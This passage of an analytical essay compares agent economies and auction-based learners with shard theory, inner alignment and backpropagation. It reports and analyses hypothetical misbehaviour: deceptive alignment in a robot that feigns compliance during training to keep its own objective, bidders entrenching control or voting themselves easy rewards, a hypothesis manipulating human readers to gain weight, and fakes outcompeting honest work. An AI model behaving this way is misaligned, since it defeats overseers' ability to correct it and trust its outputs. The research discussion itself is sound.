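Even there, shards differ from the bidders because they are made of overlapping weights, so reinforcing one can alter another. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, can rewrite one prompt without changing the others. Chang and colleagues credited their society's quick adaptation partly to this kind of separation, an advantage shards may not have.

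### Keeping rivals inactive

Shard theorists do expect some shards to act strategically. Someone who wants to stay fit may keep Oreos out of sight. Pope points out that a person who assigned one fixed value to Oreos and another to fitness would have no reason to do this, since they could weigh the two with the Oreo in view. Hiding the Oreos makes sense if seeing one activates an otherwise inactive shard, and the shards active beforehand favor a future without Oreos.

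According to LawrenceC, a shard that never becomes active receives no reinforcement, so in the longer term, shards that steer a person away from their rivals' triggers should gradually gain control. LawrenceC thinks a learner will probably become more agentic in some way like this, but isn't sure whether it would look more like shards seizing power or merging.

An agent economy can reach a similar result without foresight. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the monopolist kept the system away from the state where another bidder could have taken over, although it had no representation of its rivals. So if a trained system avoids situations in which one of its habits would control its behavior, the avoidance alone is weak evidence that some other part of the system planned it.

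The excluded bidder may also fare better than an excluded shard. Its money doesn't shrink while it is inactive, so it can wait for a chance to win unless the designer charges rent for waiting, as Qi and colleagues do.

### The missing middle stage

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, says shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thinks it mostly restates the common assumption among machine-learning researchers that networks are sets of heuristics. He thinks shards would be more interesting as points on a spectrum from heuristic to agent. For example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can develop into a utilitarianism that overrides other concerns. He accuses shard theorists of being so determined to refute the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignore how rational agents could emerge from shards.

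Another commenter was less negative about shard theory but agreed with the criticism. The theory starts with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Researchers already knew that an AI system might start as a bag of heuristics and end up as a rational agent, and wanted to know what happens in between. The commenter asked, "Haven't you just reproduced the problem but inside the head?" Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had once written about it in some detail, but got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material.

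The original essay sketches a beginning. The baby first learns to grab juice that it can see. One day it happens to turn around, sees juice and grabs it, and the reward also strengthens turning around when the baby believes that juice is behind it. Later it learns to make whatever movement it predicts will bring juice into view, which is a crude form of planning. An agent economy would explain the second step in almost the same way, since the bidder that grabs juice would pay the bidder that turned around.

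Economies have extended such chains to hundreds of bidders in Hayek3, and nobody designed the division of those bidders into cleaners, stackers and closers. An explicit economy therefore fills part of the gap by showing how a large set of simple habits can produce long, orderly behavior without a planner.

However, Hayek3's bidders did not turn into planners with long-term goals. After a week of training, nearly all of them still computed their bids with the same short formula. The system became more capable because its population and prices improved. Ngo asks how heuristics combine into larger units that pursue goals, but none of the economies described so far has a mechanism for combining two bidders into one. Economies built from language models don't help much with this question either, since their bidders can plan from the start.

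### Where new values would come from

Udell says shard theory aims to explain how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it acquires. An agent economy explains part of this. Hayek3 received its reward only for a finished copy, yet its bidders offered more for states with more correct blocks. The system came to work toward a growing stack of correct blocks, much as the baby works toward juice.

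If an operator froze all wealth and then changed the task, the bidders would presumably keep stacking. If money kept flowing, they would go broke. This can happen quickly: Chang and colleagues' society switched from the green square to the blue one soon after the reward did. A market that is still running discards a proxy once it stops paying. Pope, by contrast, describes reward as the chisel that shapes values, and holds that the resulting values don't aim at reward.

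LawrenceC doubts that proxies would last in advanced AI systems even under ordinary training, because fewer proxies match the reward perfectly as the range of training tasks widens, and training should then favor systems that pursue the reward itself. Turner replies that training never updates a learner on things that didn't happen. If a StarCraft program could earn an enormous reward through a glitch that requires 300 precise actions in a row, it would almost certainly never stumble on the glitch, so training could not favor programs that exploit it. The same limit applies to auctions, which can pay only for actions that some bidder has taken.

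In all these cases, the reward comes from outside and the designer keeps control of it. Human values seem to involve more than an outside reward. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Pope that he is a vegan, though not because he thinks meat tastes bad. Pope suggested that people may learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral principles from humans to animals. On his account, the brain also learns to assess its own thoughts and reward some of them, even when they bring no visible benefit, so a person acquires a second reward function during life. The bidders in an ordinary agent economy can't do this, because they can't change the terms of the payments they compete for.

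### A market that votes on its own rewards

Ngo has proposed a model in which the bidders do have that power. He calls them traders and credits most of the ideas to other people, especially the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. A bidder can earn money by correctly predicting what the system will observe, or by taking actions that bring reward or raise the system's expected future value. It spends money on three things:

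- control of the system's actions for a set number of steps, which it buys at auction;
- votes on which actions the system rewards and which states it values;
- the computation needed for all of this.

New bidders enter over time, and simpler ones generally enter first. Bidders that perform similar computations can save money by merging, which would address Ngo's question about how larger units form. But he admits that merging looks intractable in general because it depends so much on the bidders' internal details.

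Suppose a system initially gets reward only for food, and one bidder has become rich by predicting how people will react. It buys votes to make people's approval count as a reward. Other bidders can now make money by winning approval, and eventually the system works for approval even when no food follows. Ngo expects successful bidders to vote for values expressed in the concepts they already use for prediction and action, because using a second set would take more computation. If he is right, the values a system develops depend on which concepts have earned its bidders money.

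In a related essay, Ngo explains why beliefs, actions and values need different mechanisms. Observations eventually show which predictions were right, so a betting market can settle them. A complicated plan works only if one party controls all its steps, so an auction suits actions better. Nothing in the world settles a disagreement about values, so he proposes a vote.

Ngo prefers to pick one voter's favorite option at random, with chances in proportion to voting shares. If 70 percent of the votes favor one option and 30 percent another, the options win with those probabilities. Both sides may then prefer to switch to a compromise. The drawback, Ngo notes, is that voters have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

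### Could a rich bidder vote itself easy rewards?

One critic expected the model to end in wireheading, where a system gets reward by tampering with its own reward signal. A bidder that got rich could stay rich by voting for rewards that are easy to collect. Another critic pointed out that a bidder paid for accurate predictions might use its control of the system to create chaos that only it could predict.

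Ngo replied that people do something similar when they join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right, so a good model shouldn't rule it out. But he gave several reasons why it would not happen by default. Suppose a rich bidder spends 500 on votes that make sitting still worth 10 a turn. Every bidder can sit still, so competition drives the price of a turn up toward 10, and the rich bidder doesn't get its 500 back. To profit, it would have to reward something that only it can do, which Ngo thinks is much harder. Other bidders would also keep earning money from predictions. A rich bidder could try to prevent this by taking the system into a dark room where there is nothing left to predict. But most other bidders would vote to give the dark room a low value, so the plan would work only for a bidder that already held much of the wealth.

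The critic was not persuaded, because a bidder with most of the money doesn't need a task that only it can do. It can choose an easy task and keep investing in it forever. Earlier agent economies give some support to this reply. Ngo doesn't specify who receives the payment for a turn. If it goes to the previous winner, as in a Hayek machine, an owner that outbids everyone pays itself. It could then collect 10 a turn at no cost and recover the 500 after 50 turns. A rent on ownership, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest for other reasons, would make this more expensive.

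Ngo also suggested giving votes diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² units of money. A bidder with 10,000 units could then buy only 100 votes, while a hundred bidders with 100 each could buy 10 apiece, or 1,000 in all. This would protect the majority well, but only if a rich bidder can't split itself into a hundred poorer ones. Rich bidders in Baum and Durdanovic's economy routinely copied themselves, and under quadratic voting such copying would create extra votes as well as competitors. The rule would also discourage the merging that Ngo wants to explain. Two bidders with 100 each can buy 20 votes between them, but if they merge, their 200 buys only 14.

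When the critic objected that real learning must have some reward that the bidders don't control, Ngo proposed representing that reward as a subsidy. For instance, people seem to have an inborn sensitivity to social status, so the model could include a bidder that cares about status and receives a regular income. This bidder would keep its influence even if the others prospered in ways that had nothing to do with status. The outcome would then depend on the size of the subsidy, and the model has no rule for setting it.

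The critic saw only two real solutions to entrenched wealth, occasional random actions and gifts of money to other bidders, and disliked both. Oesterheld and colleagues' small allowances work like such gifts, and in their setting they provably suffice to keep giving poor bidders another chance. But their bidders can't change the reward. In Ngo's model, a rich bidder can change the standard first, so a poor bidder with a better idea might win a turn, perform well by the old standard and earn nothing. Ngo calls the model "super messy and hacky", and so far the arguments for and against it are informal.

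### How choices depend on who holds the wealth

Once money buys votes, the distribution of wealth becomes part of what the system values. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a more general version of this point in a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and in a later conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged the two exchanges into a stylized dialogue between himself and Wentworth. Their example is a market in peppers and mushrooms with two members. Alice, who cares more about peppers, scores her holdings as peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms, scores his as peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms.

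Suppose one member owns nearly everything, and the market price of a mushroom is 3 peppers. At that price, Alice holds six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob holds one and a half times as many. An outsider now offers the market 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms, all or nothing.

| Rich member | Holdings before | Score before | Holdings after | Score after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
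| Alice | 120 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 288,000 | 180 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 324,000 | Accepts |
| Bob | 30 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 12,000 | 90 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 9,000 | Refuses |

(The dialogue uses different figures and accidentally swaps the two members' ratios, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.) The two markets have the same members and the same price but give opposite answers, so someone who knew only the price could not predict the answer. Wentworth concludes that a market doesn't in general behave like one agent with fixed preferences over goods.

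Soares answers that the market may still have consistent preferences about who gets what, rather than about total quantities. Wentworth then describes two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each trade hurts one member, so the market refuses both, although together they would give Alice two peppers and leave Bob no worse off. Soares replies that competent members would accept both trades and have Alice give Bob one of the peppers. He argues that smart agents that value resources will find a way to make such side payments. Wentworth partly agrees but doubts that most real systems work this way, since the pancreas and the thalamus, for example, don't make side deals over energy.

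Shards probably fall somewhere between those organs and Soares's ideal traders. Pope once thought that shards would make every trade and insurance contract that benefited them, but he later changed his mind. Working out the right terms would require a person to predict every context in which each shard might become active, and he thinks the computation would grow exponentially. Existing agent economies have a different limit: bidders can sell control of the present turn, but they can't pay a rival to stay out of a later auction. If shards were bidders in such an economy, one that represented an abstract concern for fitness couldn't pay the one for eating Oreos not to bid when an Oreo appears tomorrow.

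In an ordinary agent economy, the distribution of wealth matters mainly when a bidder can't afford to bid its own estimate. If one bidder values a turn at 10 but has only 6, and another values it at 8 and has 20, the second wins. A clone of the first bidder with enough money would correct this, because both bidders are ultimately paid out of the same system reward. Clones are no remedy in Ngo's model, because a change in wealth also changes the votes, which determine what counts as a better action. Two copies of such a system could start with the same bidders and end up working toward different things because of a few differences in luck early on.

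## Are the bidders inner optimizers?

The bidders in Ngo's model save money and buy votes to get their own way, so it's easy to read goals into them. There is less reason to do this with the bidders in economies that researchers have built. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. In their terms, everything that training produces has a purpose, which is what training optimized it to do, but only an optimizer also has a goal, which is what it optimizes for itself.

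### One bidder in Hayek3

A bidder in Baum and Durdanovic's economy simulates its moves before it bids. This looks like part of a search, since the bidder generates an option and scores it, but it considers only one option. The score determines how much the bidder offers for the turn and doesn't affect which moves it would make if it won.

The usual bidding formula depends on the number of correct blocks and does not include profit. A bidder's wealth caps its bids, but the auction code enforces this cap, not the bidder's program. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe such bidders as programs and "not utility-maximizers".

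A bidder that pursued profit would change its behavior once it learned that the task paid for something new, whereas a stacker would keep stacking until it ran out of money.

The language for Rush Hour came closer to allowing a real search. A program could have up to 20,000 elements, check whether a move had succeeded, and go back to a car it had dealt with earlier. In principle, a bidder could have used these features to try several plans and keep the best one, but Baum and Durdanovic don't describe any that did.

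### A bidder that learns

Chang and colleagues' bidders are harder to classify because each combines a small network that sets the bids with an algorithm that trains the network to raise the bidder's profit. The algorithm searches through possible network weights and scores them by profit, so it is an optimizer. But it isn't an inner optimizer, because the researchers wrote it.

The network was trained, but it maps a state directly to a distribution over bids, and search would help little on its tasks. In the task with one state, the right bid never changes. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play, so training doesn't have to produce an optimizer.

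A bigger network with a harder task could have its own inner alignment problem. It would be trained to maximize profit, but it might end up pursuing something that merely correlated with profit during training.

A bidder made from a language model can meet the definition temporarily, because it is searching while it works out the expected profit from several bids and chooses the best one. But if its goal comes from the prompt and its ability to reason comes from earlier training, selection within the economy produced neither.

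### The auction as a whole

The auction in Hayek3 is a better candidate for an inner optimizer than any of its bidders. It searches through possible sequences of moves by comparing the bidders' simulated results and carrying out the moves behind the highest bid. Baum and Durdanovic say that Hayek3 searches a few hundred such sequences, while classical planning programs search a much larger space of single actions.

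The scores come from many formulas, but the definition refers to one objective. This matters little in Blocks World because nearly all the formulas have the same form.

A more important reservation is that programmers wrote the search, while evolution supplied the moves to consider and the formulas that score them. Hubinger and colleagues call a similar arrangement hard-coded optimization and think it might make training less likely to produce its own search. But they warn that the learned objective can still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

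Hayek3 gives a small example of how a learned objective can differ from the intended one. Its bidders evolved a rough substitute for the built-in count of correct blocks, but the substitute also counts positions where both stacks are empty. The two formulas give different numbers only when the copy is complete.

If anything in Hayek3 should be called an inner optimizer, it is the trained economy, with the bidders as its parts. Hubinger and colleagues likewise insist that the term refers to a whole model. This reading also fits *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys problems in formalizing how an agent reasons when it is part of its own environment and points out that such an agent's parts can work at cross purposes.

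Chang and colleagues' auction is a weaker case because it picks the highest of a few bids without simulating anything. If this counts as a search, so does an image classifier's choice of the highest-scoring label, but Hubinger and colleagues say such classifiers are generally not optimizers. They concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

Some alignment researchers think the definition of an optimizer is too narrow to capture the danger. Humans would presumably not meet it, since no part of the brain seems to store one explicit objective. A small network trained in a game with chests and keys learned to head for the nearest key, so it acts like a key collector even though it runs no search. Drift in Hayek3 was similar, because bidders found the loopholes through mutation. Showing that the bidders don't meet the definition therefore doesn't show that they will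 behave safely.

### Profit as a proxy for reward

Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" to mean that the training objective matches what the programmers want, and "inner alignment" to mean that an inner optimizer's objective matches the training objective. In an agent economy, the task rewards the system for doing what the designer wants, and payment rules add an extra step by turning that reward into profits. Selection on profit then leaves bidders whose programs compute something other than reward or profit, such as the number of correct blocks.

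Profit is a good proxy for the system reward as long as the payment rules are sound. The paper's closest parallel is a robot that maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Similarly, a bidder that really pursued profit would do useful work when that was the easiest way to make money, but it would also exploit a bug that gave out free money.

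The count of correct blocks is a different kind of proxy, because raising it helps bring about the reward. A comparable case is a robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, but the robot would scatter the dust again if that let it sweep more.

Bidders differ from inner optimizers in that the designer wrote their profit formula and can change it, whereas nobody specifies an inner optimizer's objective. Training arrives at that objective because it happens to produce good results. A faulty payment rule that bidders exploit is therefore most like a badly chosen training objective, which is an outer alignment problem. The gap between profit and what a bidder's program computes is closer to inner misalignment.

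This affects how easily a designer can fix the problem. A market bubble is visible in the accounts, and Chang and colleagues could change the payment rule in response. But a designer would first have to discover an unspecified objective, and the system's behavior may not reveal it. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, so a system that maximizes button presses behaves identically to one that maximizes lamplight.

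### Holding on to control

One might expect a bidder with goals to try to stay in charge, and the Hayek rules seem to make this easy. An owner that outbids everyone else pays itself, so it gives up only the money it would have made by selling.

Usually that loss is enough to deter it. Suppose the best rival offers P for the turn. If the owner keeps the turn, it collects a reward r for acting again and can sell the resulting state for P′. Leaving out discounting, it gains by holding on only if

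r + P′ > P

If prices are accurate, P is the most that any rival could make from the position. An owner that can make more than P has a better action than any rival, so the system gains when that owner stays in control. In the Rush Hour example, bidder 1198 bought the turn from itself and used it to finish the puzzle.

Keeping ownership harms the system when the offers are too low. Offers may be low because there is no suitable rival, as with the monopolist that stayed put for 0.3 a step, or because the rival is too poor to bid its own estimate. An owner can also hold out for a better price. Suppose it can leave the state unchanged, and the best offer in each auction is equally likely to be 10 or 20. If it refuses every 10, it will eventually get 20, but the task gains nothing from the delay.

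Hayek3's bidders had little scope for this. Their programs couldn't read who owned the turn or what anyone else had offered, so a stacker bid the same amount whether or not it was the owner. A winner also had to run its program again, and most programs would have kept moving blocks. Time limits also made waiting risky. The puzzle that 1198 finished allowed about 23 auctions, after which the attempt would have ended without a reward.

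Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a rent that multiplies an owner's wealth by 1 − ε at every step, which makes waiting costly for bidders that can wait. In the example, an owner that refuses 10 pays rent twice on average before it gets 20, so holding out stops being profitable once the rent exceeds 5 per step. That is a rate of about 5 percent for an owner with a wealth of 100, and about 0.5 percent for one with 1,000. The rent therefore costs rich owners the most, and they are also the most able to outbid their rivals.

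The rent also falls on owners with a good reason to stay. At 1 percent per step, a useful plan that takes ten steps costs the owner almost a tenth of its wealth. If the rent leaves circulation, a high rate also risks the kind of collapse Baum and Durdanovic saw when they set their tax too high.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a different kind of entrenchment, in which an inner optimizer avoids being changed by training. In their example, a robot will make five runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If the robot goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B just once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B in the other three runs.

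"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls this behavior deceptive alignment and presents it as hypothetical. It requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

A monopolist bidder keeps control without any of this, because the payment rules reward the behavior that harms the system. The deceptive robot, by contrast, temporarily does what training rewards in order to keep its objective.

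An owner's rights also protect only its turn to act. Chang and colleagues' algorithm can still retrain the owner's network, and Baum and Durdanovic's system can still delete an owner that runs out of money. Gradient descent doesn't buy the weights it changes, so a component of a network can't block a change by refusing to sell. It could affect how it is modified only through the behavior that training responds to.

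### Short-sighted bidders and far-sighted prices

Deceptive alignment requires foresight, and Demski argues that learning tends to produce short-sighted systems. *Partial Agency* considers a network that answers a series of questions and could manipulate the later ones. Suppose one pattern in the network loses 1 by giving a slightly worse answer now, which makes the next question easier, for a gain of 5. Training strengthens whatever patterns answer the easier question well. If ten patterns, including the manipulative one, do so equally well, each gets 0.5. The network as a whole ends up 4 ahead and the other nine patterns gain, but the manipulative pattern ends up 0.5 behind and may not "make rent", as Demski puts it.

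Demski calls the result partial agency, because the network improves its score through some channels of influence but not others. He suspects that selection produces this by default. Learning depends on repeated trials with feedback, and effects outside a trial earn no credit. Partial agency is desirable in this example, since a predictor should fit its answers to the world without changing it.

In an agent economy, resale can make the manipulation profitable, because a bidder that wants to answer the easy question has to buy the turn from the bidder that made it easy. If competition pushes the price up to 5, the manipulator makes a profit of 4. Each bidder still needs to look only one sale ahead, because the price already reflects later payoffs. A chain of short-sighted bidders can therefore work toward a distant payoff, including one that the designer would prefer they ignore. Demski likewise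 notes that reinforcement learning tracks effects over time in a way that supervised learning doesn't.

Demski doesn't think the argument rules out inner optimizers. Once a network contains one, few other patterns have the information needed to share in the gains from its strategy, so training keeps strengthening it. The inner optimizer could also give short-sighted answers during training while having longer-term goals.

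Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* adds an argument he calls potentially crazy. A predictor can compare each prediction with what happened, but a system that is learning to act never observes what its other options would have earned. It therefore needs a model that predicts value, and Demski suspects that relying on a model always makes a learner short-sighted in some way. He also worries that a system's goals could corrupt its predictions unless the two are kept separate. An auction combines them because a bid is both a prediction of value and a move in a contest for money, which is why Gemp and colleagues' bidders offer less than their estimates of what a turn is worth.

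Selection can even favor a component for making the whole system worse. Demski's example is a predictor that weighs many hypotheses by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward those that gave the highest probability to what happened. Suppose each hypothesis can also write messages to a log that people read. A hypothesis gains no advantage from a message that makes the world more predictable for all of them, but it gains weight from one that makes people do something only it predicted.

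Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and each would normally assign 90 percent probability to whatever happens. One of them then uses the log to bring about an event to which it assigned 50 percent and the other 10 percent. The system gave this event only 30 percent, so its predictions have become much worse, but the manipulating hypothesis's weight rises from 50 to 83 percent. Demski compares this to a gene for producing a toxic gas that harms the gene's carriers slightly less than everyone else.

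A reader asked how a hypothesis could "want" a better score. Demski answered that he meant only that hypotheses which behave this way tend to gain weight, so the example requires selection but not search.

Unlike the manipulative hypothesis, which is not charged for the damage it causes, a bidder must buy the turn before it can do any. Suppose rivals can earn 100 from the current position and bid nearly that much. A bidder that plans to change the lock, so that only it can reach the parcel, has to pay nearly 100 for the chance to earn 100. If the rivals bid too little, the price no longer protects against this plan, and keeping control becomes profitable.

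### Markets that select planners

Selection for profit may still produce bidders that pursue profit. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". A market compares offers, but the bidders have to think of them. In real markets the bidder is often a firm, and firms mostly run on plans and orders. A cleaning contractor, for example, competes for contracts but assigns work to its janitors rather than auctioning it among them.

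Gwern's explanation starts from credit assignment. Bankruptcy gives a firm one piece of information about millions of decisions, which is far too little to learn from. Firms therefore rely on faster but sometimes misleading internal measures, such as the number of daily users. The market eventually removes firms whose measures mislead them too badly.

One of Gwern's examples is a DeepMind system for playing capture the flag. Thirty programs learned from points scored during matches, while a slower process replaced the weaker ones with mutated copies of the stronger ones. That process also selected the programs' internal reward schemes, because a program could collect many points and still lose. Selection therefore acted on learners with their own objectives, which is the situation that worries people about inner alignment. Gwern also notes that selection among firms is weak because they can't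 copy themselves accurately. Selection among bidders could be much stronger, since programs can be copied exactly.

Whether the bidders in an agent economy would become inner optimizers depends partly on how varied each bidder's work is. Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model in which training provides a fixed amount of optimization, which can go toward tuning habits for each kind of situation or building a search that works in all of them. Suppose the total is 1,000 units, and building a search uses 200 and contributes the equivalent of 5 in every situation. With ten kinds of situation, tuning alone provides 100 units for each, while building the search and tuning with the remainder provides 85. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone provides 1 unit for each, and building the search raises this to 5.8.

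A specialist bidder faces few kinds of situation, so it has less to gain from searching. Hayek3's tax on computation also discourages search. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if optimizers arise anyway, a penalty on running time favors those with simple proxy objectives, because these take less computation to pursue.

Language models can already plan, so an economy built from them would only have to select the ones that plan for profit. Constantine, Pan and Ganesh describe early experiments in *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, in which communities of language-model programs prove theorems and learn from their profits and losses. They ask, among other things, whether selection makes the communities more profitable. Higher profits alone would not mean that any program was trying to make money.

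### Customers in place of a reward function

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the reward function with "consumers" who bid for the states they want, which might help a system learn from people with different preferences. One critic in an online discussion of using markets this way to align AI said that markets have worse inner alignment problems than backpropagation, and considered the design certain to be catastrophically misaligned. The bidders pursue whatever currency the designer defines, so the designer has to pay for things that are good and not for things that are merely labeled good.

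The proposal's defender asked where anyone had shown this and argued that markets generally do what their customers want. On this view, most market failures come from transaction costs. Customers' lack of information still has to be solved, but the designer of a virtual market can set it up so that other problems, such as harm to third parties, can't occur. Sellers may trick customers, but if any method of overseeing AI works, customers will buy the information it provides.

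The claim about third parties holds only in a restricted setting. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define a "wide market" in which each bidder owns part of the state, such as a quantity of iron ore, and can change only what it owns. This rules out harm to third parties by assumption, but a program acting on the internet can affect things it doesn't own. The paper also leaves open how to divide the state among bidders that can't see all of it.

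Whether customers get what they want depends on what they can check. Suppose a customer pays 100 for a research report. An honest report costs 30 to produce and a convincing fake costs 5, so the honest report makes a profit of 70 and the fake makes 95. Selection favors the fake even if no bidder intends to deceive. If the customer can pay 10 for a check that catches every fake, and refuses to pay for any fake it catches, the fake loses 5 and the honest report still makes 70. The defender's case therefore requires a check that customers can afford, sold by a bidder that can't profit by faking the check.

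## Mathematical links between markets and gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, without customers, auctions or accounts, so lessons from agent economies apply to them only if the two kinds of learning have something in common. They share some mathematics, since a market price equals a gradient under certain conditions. But those conditions exclude much of what lets a bidder profit at the system's expense.

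### Prices as derivatives

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and the loss is a single number that measures how bad its output is. To lower the loss, gradient descent uses a derivative for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass. It starts from the last calculation, whose effect on the loss is easy to work out, and moves toward the input, using the chain rule to multiply the derivative found so far by the derivative of each calculation in turn.

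Wentworth (2018), in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, finds the same multiplication in a supply chain. One company turns natural gas into ethylene, another turns the ethylene into plastic, and a third molds the plastic into containers. Each company takes prices as given and buys more input until one more unit would cost exactly what it brings in. At that point,

price of input = price of output × extra output per extra unit of input

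Suppose firm A turns x units of gas into 4√x units of plastic, and firm B turns m units of that plastic into 24√m containers. From 16 units of gas, A makes 16 units of plastic and B makes 96 containers, which sell for 1 each. One more unit of plastic would let B make about 12/√16 = 3 more containers, so plastic costs 3 per unit. One more unit of gas would let A make about 2/√16 = 0.5 more units of plastic, so gas costs 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit.

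The same numbers can be derived as gradients, without using profit. If B had 16.1 units of plastic instead of 16, it would make about 96.3 containers, a gain of 3 per unit of plastic. The whole chain turns x units of gas into 48·x^(1/4) containers, and the derivative of that function at x = 16 is 1.5.

Wentworth's argument assumes a market at equilibrium in which no company is large enough to move prices. He describes a market away from equilibrium as an unusual variant of gradient descent that uses local information to move roughly downhill, but he doesn't derive this. Branching chains also complicate the comparison, because two factories can't both use the same ton of plastic the way two later steps of a program can both use the same number.

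The price of plastic in the chain is the value of slightly more plastic, whereas a bid in a Hayek machine is a price for a whole situation, such as the open door that the door bidder sold for 80 in the parcel example. Bids can show which of the available actions is best, but a gradient also shows how to change an action into a better one that nobody has tried yet. This matters for a system like Hayek3, which got stuck on Rubik's cube because random mutation had stopped producing better bidders.

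### A market that reproduces a network

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend Wentworth's result to markets with many goods. If a bidder can predict the prices of what it produces, it can use the chain rule to work out what to offer for its inputs. Once the pattern of trade is fixed, customers' bids determine all the other prices through backpropagation.

They also prove that for any fully connected network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their total input is negative, some market performs the same forward pass, the calculation from input to output. In the construction, the state is the numbers inside the network, and each bidder's action is to apply a particular set of weights to the current layer's numbers and pass on the result. Only bidders whose weights match the network's layers have money, so they win every auction and the market produces the same output as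 the network.

The proof does not explain how the market would learn those weights, because the right bidders are chosen by hand. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state that their market trains by transferring wealth, not by backpropagation. Money can move from a worse bidder to a better one, but this doesn't adjust any bidder's weights. A layer with only ten weights, each with ten possible values, allows ten billion possible bidders. A gradient step adjusts all ten weights at once.

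Another difficulty is that the reward in the construction is minus the network's loss. The usual losses are never negative, so the bidders' total wealth could only stay level or fall once they began to trade. A working version would need some other source of income.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that blindly listing bidders is inefficient compared with using gradients, and that the system would have to store many more bidders than the network has parts. They suggest hybrids in which the system uses backpropagation by default and a market only to change its structure, or in which each bidder trains its own weights by backpropagation.

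### Firms that make the same updates as backpropagation

*Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a 2026 essay by one of the same two researchers, gives a stronger result. It describes a chain economy with raw materials at one end and a single consumer at the other. Each firm corresponds to a whole layer of a neural network, and each good to one unit in that layer. The forward pass is then production, and the prices implied by the consumer's preferences are the gradients that backpropagation computes.

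The new step is to give each firm adjustable settings, which play the part of weights. If every firm changes its settings in the direction that raises its own profit, at prices it treats as fixed, the changes are identical to those of gradient descent on the whole network. (Here the network is raising the consumer's satisfaction, which is the same as lowering a loss.)

This is easy to check with the two firms. A's setting is the 4 in 4√x and B's is the 24 in 24√m.

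| Firm | Setting | Profit gained per unit increase in the setting | Containers gained per unit increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 × √16 = 12 | 12 |
| B | 24 | 1 × √16 = 4 | 4 |

Neither firm needs to know anything about the other's production. A only needs to know that plastic sells for 3, because that price already includes B's contribution.

The result depends on firms treating prices as fixed. In this example, once a firm accounts for its own effect on prices, its profit stops tracking the system's reward. Suppose A realizes that making more plastic lowers the price. B will pay 12/√m per unit, so A's revenue from m units is 12√m, and the gain from raising its setting falls from 12 to 6. If improving the setting costs A anything, it may stop too soon. If the price fell more steeply, A could even profit by making less plastic.

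The essay also connects these prices with Q-values. If the economy contains only one indivisible good, such as the right to act, and the firms pass it along, the price recursion becomes the recursion for Q-values. The economies of bidders and the chain of firms therefore pass value backward by closely related equations, but Hayek3 improved its parts through mutation and bankruptcy, while the chain economy uses derivatives.

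The theorem assumes that each firm in the chain economy already faces the correct price at every step, rather than discovering it by trading. In practice, backpropagation computes that price. The essay's author also acknowledges having assumed how firms shift their output between buyers, and says that a proper justification would need to include wealth and budgets. The theorem therefore leaves out the parts of a market that caused most of the trouble in agent economies.

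### Why parasites lose their income

In Baum's objection to shared rewards, a fifth active rule lowered the total reward from 100 to 90 and still collected an equal share of 18. Let s be the strength of that rule's influence, between 0 and 1, so the total is 100 − 10s. The derivative with respect to s is −10, so gradient training would weaken this rule, which equal shares had strengthened. A parasite that doesn't change the result has a derivative of 0 and gets no stronger. Strong overgeneral rules also lose their advantage under gradient training, because earnings in one state no longer help a rule outbid a specialist in another.

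Demski claims in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that backpropagation is the correct version of the bucket brigade. The bucket brigade passes back whatever the next rule pays, while backpropagation passes back the effect on the final result.

Chang and colleagues describe a network's weights as "globally coupled together by the same optimization problem", with no problems of their own, and compare training them this way to a command economy. A weight has no budget and can't save, go bankrupt or refuse a sale. Drift requires a profit that can rise when the system reward doesn't, and a weight trained on exact gradients has no such profit.

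Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2014), in *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape*, prove that backpropagation in a network of rectified units is equivalent to a collection of local learners, each lowering its own loss. Each local loss is the unit's output multiplied by an error signal that backpropagation derives from the overall loss and recomputes for every example. Because the local and overall losses have the same gradient, a unit can't lower its own loss at the expense of the overall loss, at least for small steps.

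However, exact credit doesn't guarantee that training will remove unused parts of a network. A part with a derivative of 0 is charged no rent, so it can stay indefinitely unless training includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights. A rectified unit that outputs zero on every example is the closest equivalent to a bankrupt agent. It receives no gradient, so it can't recover unless changes in earlier layers make it active again.

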